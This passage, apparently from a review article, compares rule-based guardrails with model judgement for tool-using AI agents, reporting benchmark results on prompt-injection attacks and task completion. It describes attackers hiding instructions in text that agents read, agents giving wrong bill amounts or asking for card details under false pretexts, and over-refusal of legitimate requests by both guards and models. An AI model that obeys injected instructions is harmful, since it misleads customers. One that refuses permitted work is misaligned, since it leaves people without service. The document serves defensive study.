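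Sankar and colleagues define in formal logic what each rule means for a sequence of events, separately from the program that evaluates the rules. They then prove that, for every possible history, the program allows a call exactly when the logical definition does. The computer checks the proof once, when it builds the policy, so nothing needs to be proved while the agent is working.

This guarantee assumes that the snapshot describes the database correctly and that every call that matters passes through LeanGuard. The proof doesn't cover the step that turns a conversation into a record of the customer's consent. It also can't show that the policy is right. If a developer forgot to require that the customer own the order, LeanGuard would still enforce the faulty policy. A model helped draft the 45 rules in the policies for one of the benchmarks, and people corrected them by hand.

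In that benchmark, τ²-bench, simulated customers make requests to a shop, an airline and a phone company. The other, DTap, tests whether attackers can misuse an agent directly through the user's request or indirectly through text the agent reads. The table combines results for five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. When LeanGuard blocked a call, it returned the failed rule and a hint to the agent.

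| Benchmark | Measure | No guard | LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Forbidden calls that changed the database | At least 33 | 0 |
| τ²-bench | Tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| τ²-bench, shop only | Tasks completed | 73.9% | 66.0% |
| DTap | Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| DTap | Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| DTap | Harmless tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |
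| DTap, phone company only | Direct attacks that succeeded | 55.1% | 2.4% |
| DTap, phone company only | Harmless tasks completed | 75.1% | 75.3% |

The zero in the first row is guaranteed, because the rules that block calls also define which calls are forbidden. On τ²-bench, the 33 forbidden calls occurred in 28 of 1,390 conversations, and agents with LeanGuard completed about 25 fewer tasks, a difference that could be due to chance. The drop in the shop tasks seems less likely to be chance, because it also appeared when Sankar and colleagues ran one model four times on a smaller set of tasks, where completion fell from 86.9 to 75.0 percent. One of the shop rules is stricter than the benchmark's own policy and blocked 158 calls, which may explain part of the drop.

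The hints seem to help. When LeanGuard reported only that it hadn't executed the call, agents completed 68.9 percent of the τ²-bench tasks. When it also gave the failed rule and a hint, agents met the missing requirement and repeated the call successfully 48 times, compared with 34 times without this information.

The large drop in harmless tasks completed on DTap comes mostly from the policy that Sankar and colleagues chose. It let the agent read records but not change anything, so any task that involved a booking or a trade failed. About half of the lost tasks were medical tasks where the agent wasn't even allowed to register the patient. The policy also makes the protection look better than it would be in a working product. The phone company is the fairest case, because its harmless tasks rarely require a change.

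In all 289 attacks that still succeeded, LeanGuard allowed no call that changed anything. The harm came from the agent's reply, which might give a wrong bill amount or ask for card details under a false pretext. A layer that replies only with fixed messages and fills in the amount from the billing record would prevent both.

Agents also choose wrong arguments. Of the 1,702 calls LeanGuard blocked on τ²-bench, 268 would have used a record that didn't belong to the customer. In a separate test, Sankar and colleagues had a program search for a permitted value close to the original in 252 blocked calls whose only fault was an argument value. It found one for 88 of them, usually within a few milliseconds, and 64 of these corrections sent a refund to the original payment method. The shop's list would make these refund corrections unnecessary because it takes the card from the order's record.

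### Rules that a model drafts and a program applies

Writing rules for every tool is a lot of work, and a language model can do some of it in advance. In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a model proposes rules based on descriptions of the tools, examples of harmless tasks and records of successful attacks. The rules refer to a fixed set of fields, such as whether the user's task requires the tool or whether an argument came from untrusted text.

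A solver then searches for a combination of field values that would make the draft rules permit something a safety requirement forbids. If it finds one, the model revises the rules. If it finds none, the requirement holds for every combination. People review the result, and the rules are then fixed. When the agent proposes a call, ordinary code computes some of the fields and a language model fills in others by choosing from a few allowed values. A program then applies the rules. The solver's guarantee doesn't cover whether the field values are correct, so if the model wrongly marks an attacker's address as the user's own, the program may allow the call.

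They tested the system on two benchmarks in which attackers hide instructions in emails, web pages and other text that an agent reads. AgentDyn is the harder of the two for a fixed policy because its legitimate tasks require the agent to follow some third-party instructions. The task figures below are for runs without an attack.

| Benchmark | Agent's model | Tasks completed, no guard | Tasks completed, ActGov | Attacks succeeded, no guard | Attacks succeeded, ActGov |
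|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn | Qwen3.6-flash | 66.7% | 66.7% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| AgentDyn | MiniMax-M2.5 | 65.0% | 61.7% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| AgentDyn | DeepSeek-v4-pro | 76.7% | 60.0% | 8.6% | 0.7% |
| AgentDyn | GPT-4o mini | 46.7% | 43.3% | 11.1% | 0.7% |
| AgentDojo | Qwen3.6-flash | 85.7% | 71.4% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo | MiniMax-M2.5 | 85.7% | 73.5% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo | DeepSeek-v4-pro | 87.8% | 75.5% | 6.1% | 0.0% |
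| AgentDojo | GPT-4o mini | 65.3% | 61.2% | 3.6% | 0.0% |

ActGov stopped nearly all attacks, but few succeeded without it, and it often blocked more tasks from being completed than attacks from succeeding. With DeepSeek on AgentDyn's 280 attack cases, successful attacks fell from 24 to 2, while completed tasks fell from 204 to 143. Losing 61 tasks to stop 22 attacks is worthwhile only if a successful attack is about three times as bad as a failed task, which is surely true for an agent that can send money. On AgentDojo, a competing system called Progent kept more of DeepSeek's tasks than ActGov did, 81.6 percent, and let through 0.8 percent of attacks.

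How well the rules are drafted affects usefulness much more than safety. GPT-5.5 proposed the rules for the main results, and humans reviewed them. When Zhang and colleagues removed the review, shortened the process and had other models draft the rules for AgentDyn, the attack success rate stayed at or below 0.7 percent. But DeepSeek completed 53.3 percent of tasks under the best of these sets of rules and 28.3 percent under the worst. This makes sense because the system blocks whatever its rules don't permit, so a gap in the rules usually blocks a legitimate action.

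Rules drafted for one benchmark and applied to the other stopped every attack but left most tasks unfinished. DeepSeek's completion rate fell to 10.0 percent on AgentDyn and 22.4 percent on AgentDojo. An operator who adds tools should therefore expect to draft and review new rules for them.

Microsoft's *ADR 0004* (2026), a design record for a toolkit that checks agents' actions before they run, adopts a similar division of labour as policy. The decision, accepted in March 2026, keeps language models out of the step that allows or denies an action. The toolkit applies written rules instead, either in its own format or in a policy language such as Cedar. Microsoft chose rules because the same input always gives the same result, people can test and audit the rules, and the check doesn't depend on the wording of a prompt or on a model being available. A check against written rules also takes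 less than a millisecond, while a guard based on a language model adds tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

The drawback, according to the record, is that any reasoning about nuanced text has to happen outside the check, for example when people draft the rules or review findings from a trial mode. On a strict reading, this would exclude ActGov, whose rules have to wait for a model to fill in some of the fields. The reasons given for this design are reliability and speed, and the record contains no evidence that written rules make better decisions than a model would.

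### Why a finite list escapes an impossibility result

Checking actions from a list has another advantage over checking free text, because for some policies no program can check every possible text without error. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, show exactly when this happens. They treat a policy as a fixed set B of forbidden outputs. A guard is a program that receives a prompt and an output, always finishes, and either blocks or passes the output. It is exact if it blocks every output in B and passes all others.

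Their theorem assumes that the language model can produce every finite string of characters. An exact guard then exists if and only if B is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can determine for every string whether it belongs to B.

An algorithm that decides B can serve as the guard. Conversely, an exact guard can be used to build an algorithm that decides B. Given any string w, the algorithm goes through all combinations of a prompt and the random choices the model could make, running the model on each until it produces w. This search must end, since the model can produce every string. The algorithm then gives the guard that prompt together with w, and the guard blocks w exactly when w is in B.

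Many policies about what a text does are undecidable. An example is a ban on programs that delete a file. For any program M, one can write a new program that simulates M without touching any files and then deletes a file. The new program breaks the ban exactly when M stops. A perfect guard could therefore be used to determine, for every M, whether it stops, and Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this.

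If B is undecidable, every guard is wrong about infinitely many strings. A guard that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted outputs. But the theorem doesn't limit how often a guard fails in practice, because infinitely many strings can still be extremely rare. Amer and colleagues point out that for any fixed distribution of outputs, some finite set covers, say, 99 percent of what the model produces. A guard can use the permitted strings in this set as a closed list and block everything else. It then never passes a forbidden output, and it blocks a permitted one less than 1 percent of the time.

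The theorem doesn't apply to a layer that can only choose from a finite list. With six outcomes, people can mark each one as acceptable or forbidden and store the answers in a table for the guard to look up. This works even if the policy is undecidable in general, because nobody needs an algorithm that handles every string.

In practice, the list must be short as well as finite. Any real chatbot has a maximum reply length, so it can also produce only finitely many replies, and Amer and colleagues accept that an exact guard exists for it. But with 100 different characters and replies of 1,000 characters, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible replies. The correct table exists mathematically, but nobody could fill it in. The shop benefits because its list is short enough for people to read.

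Arguments make the list longer, but not necessarily harder to check. If the shop has three actions and half a million orders, there are 1.5 million possible calls, but a program can check each one against the order's record. Checking is harder when an argument can be any text. An action called "run this script" is a single entry on the list, but checking it means predicting what an arbitrary program will do. LeanGuard blocks calls whose effect it can't determine, and on DTap these included 2,728 general shell commands.

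Amer and colleagues also show that a program can enforce a ban on named actions if and only if it sees every action before it happens and can stop each one. The shop can use such a program to guarantee that its assistant never issues a refund of more than 500 pounds. The program doesn't have to predict whether the assistant will try, because it can block the attempt when it happens.

A table of acceptable outcomes still doesn't show which outcome suits a particular customer. Cancelling order 4471 is right when the owner asks and wrong when a thief does, so the action doesn't belong on a list of forbidden outputs or a list of harmless ones. The table would need a row for each combination of guarded observation and outcome. That table is also finite if the fields are fixed and the scores are rounded, and the ordered rules are a short way of writing it. But it includes only what the fields record,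 and no table can cover everything a customer might type or every fact about who is typing. If a thief signs in with the customer's password, the guard reports that the customer is signed in, and the layer cancels the order as its rules require.

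## Fixed rules compared with a model's own judgement

A language model reading the thief's conversation might notice something wrong, even though the shop's rules allow the cancellation. It might also cancel orders that the policy protects. Several recent studies compare fixed rules with a model's own judgement, mostly on tasks where an agent looks up or changes records.

### QueryProof: rules that decide when to answer

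*Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (Lee, 2026) compares fixed rules with a model's own judgement on questions about company data. A user might ask for last month's revenue, and the system writes a database query and returns a number. Some questions have no correct query, because the company defines "revenue" in two ways or the database doesn't cover that month. A system that answers anyway returns a plausible number without warning the user that it's wrong.

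In Lee's system, QueryProof, a language model with 7 billion parameters writes the queries, but rules applied in order choose among four responses. The rules rely on a catalogue of the database's columns and a "semantic layer", a maintained list of business terms and their definitions.

- Refuse if the user asks for something prohibited, such as changing data. This check runs before the model receives the question, so an instruction hidden in the question can't influence it.
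- Abstain if the database doesn't cover the period, or if it has no column or definition for what the user wants.
- Ask if a phrase matches two or more defined measures, or a concept that the semantic layer leaves undefined. "Gross revenue" matches one measure, while "revenue" matches two.
- Otherwise, let the model write a query, check it, run it and check the result.

The model also suggests which measure a phrase refers to and what is missing from the database, but code checks both suggestions before using them. Lee tried letting the model choose between two matching measures. On the development questions, this avoided a few needless requests for clarification but produced four times as many unwarranted answers to ambiguous questions, so Lee left the option off.

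Lee ran the final test once, on 80 questions, and compared QueryProof with a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family that received only a direct prompt.

| Outcome | QueryProof | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 24 | 16 |
| Wrong number for an answerable question | 0 | 4 |
| Answered an ambiguous question | 4 | 16 |
| Answered an unanswerable question | 9 | 13 |
| Query failed to run | 0 | 16 |
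| Correctly asked, abstained or refused | 19 | 8 |
| Gave no answer, but not in the required way | 8 | 3 |
| Declined an answerable question | 12 | 1 |
| Asked for clarification of a clear question | 4 | 3 |

QueryProof responded correctly to 43 questions, a score of 0.537, and the larger model to 24, a score of 0.300. Of QueryProof's 37 answers, 13 were wrong or unwarranted (0.351), compared with 49 of the larger model's 65 (0.754). The larger model's figure includes 16 failed queries, which a user would notice. Without them, 33 of the remaining 49 answers were wrong or unwarranted (0.67), still nearly twice QueryProof's share.

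Each system answered 16 of the 32 ordinary questions correctly, and both refused all 8 prohibited requests. QueryProof did better on the 16 ambiguous questions (4 correct against 0), the 16 unanswerable ones (7 against 0) and 8 questions about columns the company had renamed or retired (8 against 0). Lee attributes the whole difference to questions that shouldn't get an answer. The outcome counts suggest a slightly different explanation, because QueryProof's 24 correct answers must include the 8 questions about changed columns. So 11 of its 19 extra successes came from withholding an answer and 8 from identifying which columns were still in use.

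QueryProof's main fault was that it declined too many answerable questions, 12 of 40, partly because of a learned confidence score. Lee had fitted this score to features such as query length and the number of tables joined. If an answer scored below a threshold, QueryProof abstained or passed the question to a larger model. A version without this step declined only 8 answerable questions and got 45 of all 80 questions right, but it also returned two wrong numbers.

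The learned score also did worse than the hand-set score it replaced. On the same 37 answers, its expected calibration error was 33.7 points, compared with 18.9 for the hand-set score, and it was worse at ranking good answers above bad ones. Lee had fitted it only on answers to answerable questions. All 13 faulty answers in the test were to questions that should have led to a clarification or an abstention, so the fitting data contained no examples of this kind of error.

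### Weighing the QueryProof result

The comparison shows little about the effect of model size, because the 32B model received no semantic layer, no checks and no chance to repair its queries. Another of Lee's baselines gave the 7B model entries retrieved from the semantic layer but let the model decide what to do. It also scored 0.300, with no correct response to any unanswerable question or any question about a changed column. This suggests that having the definitions isn't enough for a model of that size. But Lee didn't test the 32B model with the same support, and both models belong to a family from 2024, so a current model might do much better.

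Lee also didn't test QueryProof with each rule-based component removed separately, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the ordered rules, the catalogue or the checks on finished queries. The checks are useful but far from complete. They rejected none of 140 queries known to be correct, but 14 of the 86 answers that passed them during development were wrong.

The test questions weren't completely new to the system. Before the final run, Lee found five phrases in QueryProof's dictionary that matched all 16 ambiguous test questions but appeared nowhere in the development or validation questions, so they could only have come from the test set. Lee deleted them and disclosed the leak, but knowledge of the test may still have influenced other design choices.

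The 80 questions also come from only 10 templates, and questions from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. Resampling individual questions gives a 95 percent interval of 0.112 to 0.375 for QueryProof's lead of 0.237. Resampling whole templates widens the interval to −0.125 to 0.562. Lee concludes that the evidence supports the direction of the effect but not its size. That seems slightly generous because the wider interval includes zero, although ten templates are too few for that interval to be reliable.

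### How much of a policy rules can enforce

QueryProof's rules cover one narrow job. *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents*, by Hong, She and colleagues, examines how much of an agent's safety policy fixed rules could cover. They use "symbolic guardrails" to mean checks in ordinary code, such as confirming that a customer owns the ticket they want to cancel.

One study started with 80 benchmarks for the safety or security of AI agents. Of these, 49 gave the agent no safety instructions and 19 gave only broad goals, together 85 percent. Only 5 had concrete rules that apply to all of the agent's tasks. A developer can't turn "refuse anything unsafe" into a rule without first deciding what counts as unsafe, and the benchmarks' expected answers don't always settle this. In one benchmark for customer-relations software, the correct response to a question about whether a sales lead is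 qualified is to refuse on privacy grounds, but the correct response to an almost identical question elsewhere in the benchmark is to answer it.

Hong and colleagues then went through three policies sentence by sentence and judged which requirements code could guarantee.

| Policy | Requirements | Enforceable by fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| Voice assistant in a car | 18 | 17 (94%) |
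| Medical records assistant | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| All | 126 | 93 (74%) |

The 74 percent figure therefore covers only three policies, not all 80 benchmarks. The three were not a random sample, since hardly any benchmark had a policy concrete enough to analyse. Language models wrote the medical policy, and excluding it raises the share to 86 percent. A later version of the paper, *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), reports that 95 percent of the enforceable requirements need only simple checks.

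Fixed rules couldn't guarantee four kinds of requirement:

- Style, such as staying neutral in tone.
- Avoiding made-up information.
- Following a conversational procedure, such as asking who the customer is before asking about the trip.
- Common-sense judgement, such as offering compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it.

The list applies to agents that write their own replies. A layer that sends only fixed messages avoids most problems of style and invention.

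A developer can sometimes replace a judgement with a condition that code can check. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking compensation until the customer uses the word "compensation". Code can enforce this rule, but the rule differs from the policy it replaces. Compensation stays blocked for a customer who writes "I want money for the delay" and is unblocked for one who writes "I don't need compensation". An intent classifier would handle both sentences better, but then the guarantee would cover only what the layer does with the classifier's score.

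### The effect on completed tasks

Hong and colleagues tested whether rules that block actions leave more tasks unfinished. They gave agents the full policy in the prompt, with and without checks in code.

| Test | Model | Tasks with a violation, prompt only | Tasks completed, prompt only | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, 50 tasks | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, 50 tasks | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
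| Car, 100 tasks | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, 300 tasks | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The checks reduced violations to zero in every test, but only by definition, as with LeanGuard. The increase in completed tasks is more informative. Both airline differences could be due to chance, but the car and medical differences probably aren't. But in the medical test, an agent with more general tools and no checks completed 64 percent of tasks, and the checked agent's 3-point lead over it could also be due to chance.

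Based on the agents' conversations, Hong and colleagues suggest that error messages helped, much as LeanGuard's hints did, because a blocked agent could try something else instead of finishing with a wrong result.

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) report a partly independent test on the same airline benchmark. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78 percent of failures left the database in the wrong state without any error message. For example, the agent might cancel a reservation that the policy protects, and the software would accept the command because it was well formed. Four checks in code raised the share of successful runs from 29.6 to 42.0 percent. A repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain, from 30.8 to 43.1 percent. With the newer GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, but they didn't repeat that test, and the confidence interval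 for the gain almost reaches zero.

The gain is smaller when the tools already reject forbidden commands. In the benchmark's retail tasks, the shop's software rejects many forbidden changes, and Reddy and colleagues found that the same kind of check added little. With *NOMOS*, the system that compiles written policies into checks, task success rose on airline tasks and fell slightly on retail tasks, though the fall could be due to chance. LeanGuard left overall completion on this family of tasks roughly unchanged. Much of the evidence that rules help agents finish their work therefore comes from airline tasks in which the tools would otherwise accept forbidden commands.

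A model acting as judge can be less restrictive than fixed rules. *Jev-Guard* (2026) compares a fast gate, which checks actions against an editable tree of policies, with a separate call to a language model. Both prevented every attack and every policy violation that the test could detect. Agents completed 51 of 64 normal tasks with the gate and 57 with the language model. During those tasks, the gate turned down 25 proposed actions and the model turned down 3. Nobody labelled the rejected actions individually, so some may have been real mistakes by the agents. The gate was faster, taking 1.33 seconds to review a normal task compared with 4.80 for the model.

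### Putting the policy in the prompt

Operators can also write the policy into the prompt and rely on the agent to follow it. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 made forbidden calls in 98.5 percent of episodes designed to provoke them when its prompt left out the policy, and in 14.8 percent when its prompt included it. The lower rate is still far too high for an agent that can issue refunds, although ordinary customers would provoke violations much less often than this test does.

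Some of the remaining errors occur because the agent lacks the relevant facts. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested agents on risky requests while withholding the records needed to apply the organisation's rules. Adding the rules to the prompt lowered violations from 286 to 122 of 300 cases. Rules written in code would have lacked the same records, so this result supports supplying better data fields more than it supports choosing either fixed rules or the model's judgement.

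### Whether models follow the rules they state

An operator who relies on a model's judgement could ask the model what it will refuse, and *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) tests whether the answer is reliable. Each of four models described its policy for 45 categories of request, including when it would make exceptions and whether the wording of a request mattered. Another model call then classified each description. Mittal calls a rule "absolute" if the model said it would refuse every request in the category, and "opaque" if the description was too vague to test. The remaining rules allow exceptions.

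The models then received 450 prompts from a benchmark of harmful requests, along with 9,000 reworded versions that used, for example, dialect, misspellings or other languages. They also received prompts from two other benchmarks, but all the violations came from the first. The consistency score is the share of testable prompts on which a model did what its stated rule implied, averaged over categories.

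| Model | Absolute rules | Opaque rules | Consistency, all testable rules | Consistency, absolute rules | Refused, original prompts | Refused, reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 | 13 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 66% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 56% | 19% |

DeepSeek and Llama stated a rule of absolute refusal for more than 70 percent of categories but usually did not follow it. The most consistent model, o4-mini, gave no usable description of its policy for 13 categories, or 29 percent. When asked about its policy on hate speech, for example, it replied only that it couldn't share that. All four models had the same type of rule in just 5 categories.

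A model can break its own stated rule and still behave acceptably. DeepSeek's stated rule was to refuse every request for religious proselytising, but the model then wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. Most people would consider the post harmless and the rule too strict. In such cases, the stated rule is an inaccurate description of the model's behaviour, which is still a problem for an operator who relied on it.

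The scores may also exaggerate the inconsistency. Mittal's questions demanded precise commitments, which may have pushed models towards absolute rules. Software classified most replies by searching for refusal phrases, and the published examples of these phrases are all in English. If the full list is also in English, a refusal in Chinese could count as compliance, which would make the drop on reworded prompts look larger. By contrast, o4-mini gets credit for some requests that the hosting provider's filter blocked before the model could reply. Mittal also describes the judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, as external to the tested models, although it is one of the four. A second judge, GPT-4o, agreed with 87 percent of its classifications of the stated rules.

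A model that refuses most harmful requests can still make different decisions on the same request. Llama 3.1 8B refused 83 percent of the time overall, but some of its decisions changed between Larsen's repeated runs.

A rule list is much easier to predict than any of these models, although a reworded request can still change the guard's scores.

### What a system prompt changes

If a model refuses too little or too much, the operator can change its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) examine whether a stricter prompt helps the model distinguish harmful from harmless requests or just makes it refuse more of both.

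They separate the two effects with signal detection theory. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and FA the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means that the model's refusals separate the two kinds of request better. A lower c means that it refuses more readily.

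For example, a model that refuses 90 percent of harmful requests and 10 percent of harmless ones has a d′ of about 2.56 and a c of 0. Suppose a new prompt raises refusals of harmful requests to 95 percent but leaves d′ unchanged. The model then refuses about 18 percent of harmless requests, and c falls to about −0.36. An operator who looked only at harmful requests would wrongly conclude that the prompt had improved the model's judgement.

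Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 system prompts covering eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification, each at three levels of detail. They tested 13 models, ten of them on 850 requests. As the prompts became more detailed, the average criterion (c) fell steadily while sensitivity (d′) hardly changed.

| Level of detail | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| Names a priority | 2.36 | 0.506 |
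| Adds concrete conditions | 2.35 | 0.435 |
| Adds a default for uncertain cases | 2.41 | 0.363 |

A model whose averages exactly matched the first row would refuse 75 percent of harmful requests and 4.6 percent of harmless ones. If its averages matched the last row, it would refuse 80 percent of harmful requests and 5.8 percent of harmless ones.

The choice of priority had a similar effect. All 13 models refused more readily when told to prioritise refusing than when told to prioritise answering. d′ varied only slightly with the priority, from 2.25 for prompts about evidence to 2.46 for prompts about answering directly. It varied far more between models, from about 1.0 to 3.0 among the ten that received all 850 requests.

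Prompts also affected responses other than refusals. Prompts that emphasised clarification raised the share of replies asking for more information from 32.3 to 47.4 percent, but they couldn't guarantee a clarifying question the way a fixed rule can.

The evidence is weakest for the newest models. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each received only 28 to 30 requests, and only 8 of the 28 requests given to every model were harmful. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, labelled the replies without seeing the requests. The final automated labels matched a human rater's for only 68.6 percent of a sample of 105 replies from the three newest models. The main pattern still held when Gupta and Tanwisuth repeated the analysis on the ten fully tested models alone.

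Moving a threshold in a rule-based layer has the same limitation, because the score separates thieves from honest customers no better than it did before. But the operator can calculate the effect on past requests before moving it, while measuring the effect of a new sentence in a prompt requires running the model again.

### Keeping the rules up to date

*ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes rule-based security checks for agents' tools, warns that a deterministic rule can still be wrong. Somebody has to find wrong or missing rules, and the studies above contain several examples of such rules.

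One of the four checks that Reddy and colleagues tested was right only 5 percent of the time when it blocked something. Another was right all 161 times and accounted for almost the whole gain. The overall success rate didn't show this difference, so Reddy and colleagues recommend auditing each check separately. On retail tasks, 21 of the 40 violations that got past *NOMOS* broke two written policy clauses missing from its compiled rules, one governing where refunds go and the other limiting exchanges to the same item.

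A rule can also encode a misunderstanding. Lee found that QueryProof rejected correct queries because one rule barred queries from combining tables with no direct link. Of the system's 33 failures on development questions, 21 came from faults in its rules and code, and repairs reduced these to 8. Lee added a test that runs queries known to be correct through the checks, so the same fault can't return unnoticed.

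*ToolGuardian* recommends further tests, including "mutation tests", in which a developer breaks a rule to see whether any existing test fails. If the shop's developer changes the fraud threshold from 0.8 to 8 and every test still passes, the tests don't cover that rule. The paper also recommends test cases written by people who didn't write the rules, since people who miss an exception when writing a rule tend to miss it again when writing the tests.

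Dictionaries go out of date when language changes. After Lee deleted the leaked phrases, QueryProof handled only 4 of the 16 ambiguous questions correctly, which is roughly what an operator should expect when users adopt words that nobody has entered. Adding a phrase takes a minute, but first someone has to notice that it's missing. Language models handle unfamiliar wording better, which is a good reason to use one in the guard to fill in fields.

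Thresholds need to be rechecked on new data. QueryProof returned no faulty answers on the validation questions that Lee used to choose its confidence threshold, but 35.1 percent of the answers it returned on the test questions were faulty. A shop that chose its fraud threshold using last year's orders could see a similar deterioration if thieves changed their methods, and it would need newly labelled orders to detect this.

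The manager responsible for refunds should approve changes to the refund rules, because an engineer may not know which exceptions the policy allows. Staff who handle the shop's handovers are well placed to collect phrases the guard misreads. Some rules need outside expertise. Hong and colleagues left 10 enforceable medical requirements out of their test because writing them required knowledge such as the correct dosage units for each drug.

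Stored observations make rule changes safer. Before the shop adopts a new rule, a program can run last month's observations through the old and new lists and show every request whose outcome differs. The refunds manager can then review 40 changed decisions instead of guessing what would change. This only works for fields the shop was already recording, so a rule that uses a new field needs a trial period in which the layer logs the rule's decision without acting on it.

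Maintaining the rules can easily cost more than the computing they save. Lee estimates that QueryProof costs $0.0017 per correct answer and the 32B model $0.0058, a saving of 71 percent, but these figures exclude development costs. If an engineer costs $50 an hour, each hour spent on the rules cancels the saving on about 12,000 correct answers. A small operator would therefore need to justify the rules by the errors they prevent.

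Writing the policy in a prompt takes less work at first, because a change may need only a new sentence. Many operators will want the policy in both the prompt and the code, since an agent with the policy in its prompt wastes less time proposing actions that the code will block. They then have two copies to maintain. If a shop extends its return period from 30 to 60 days in the code but not in the prompt, the agent may refuse refunds that the code would have allowed, and the code won't catch the error because the agent never proposes the refund.
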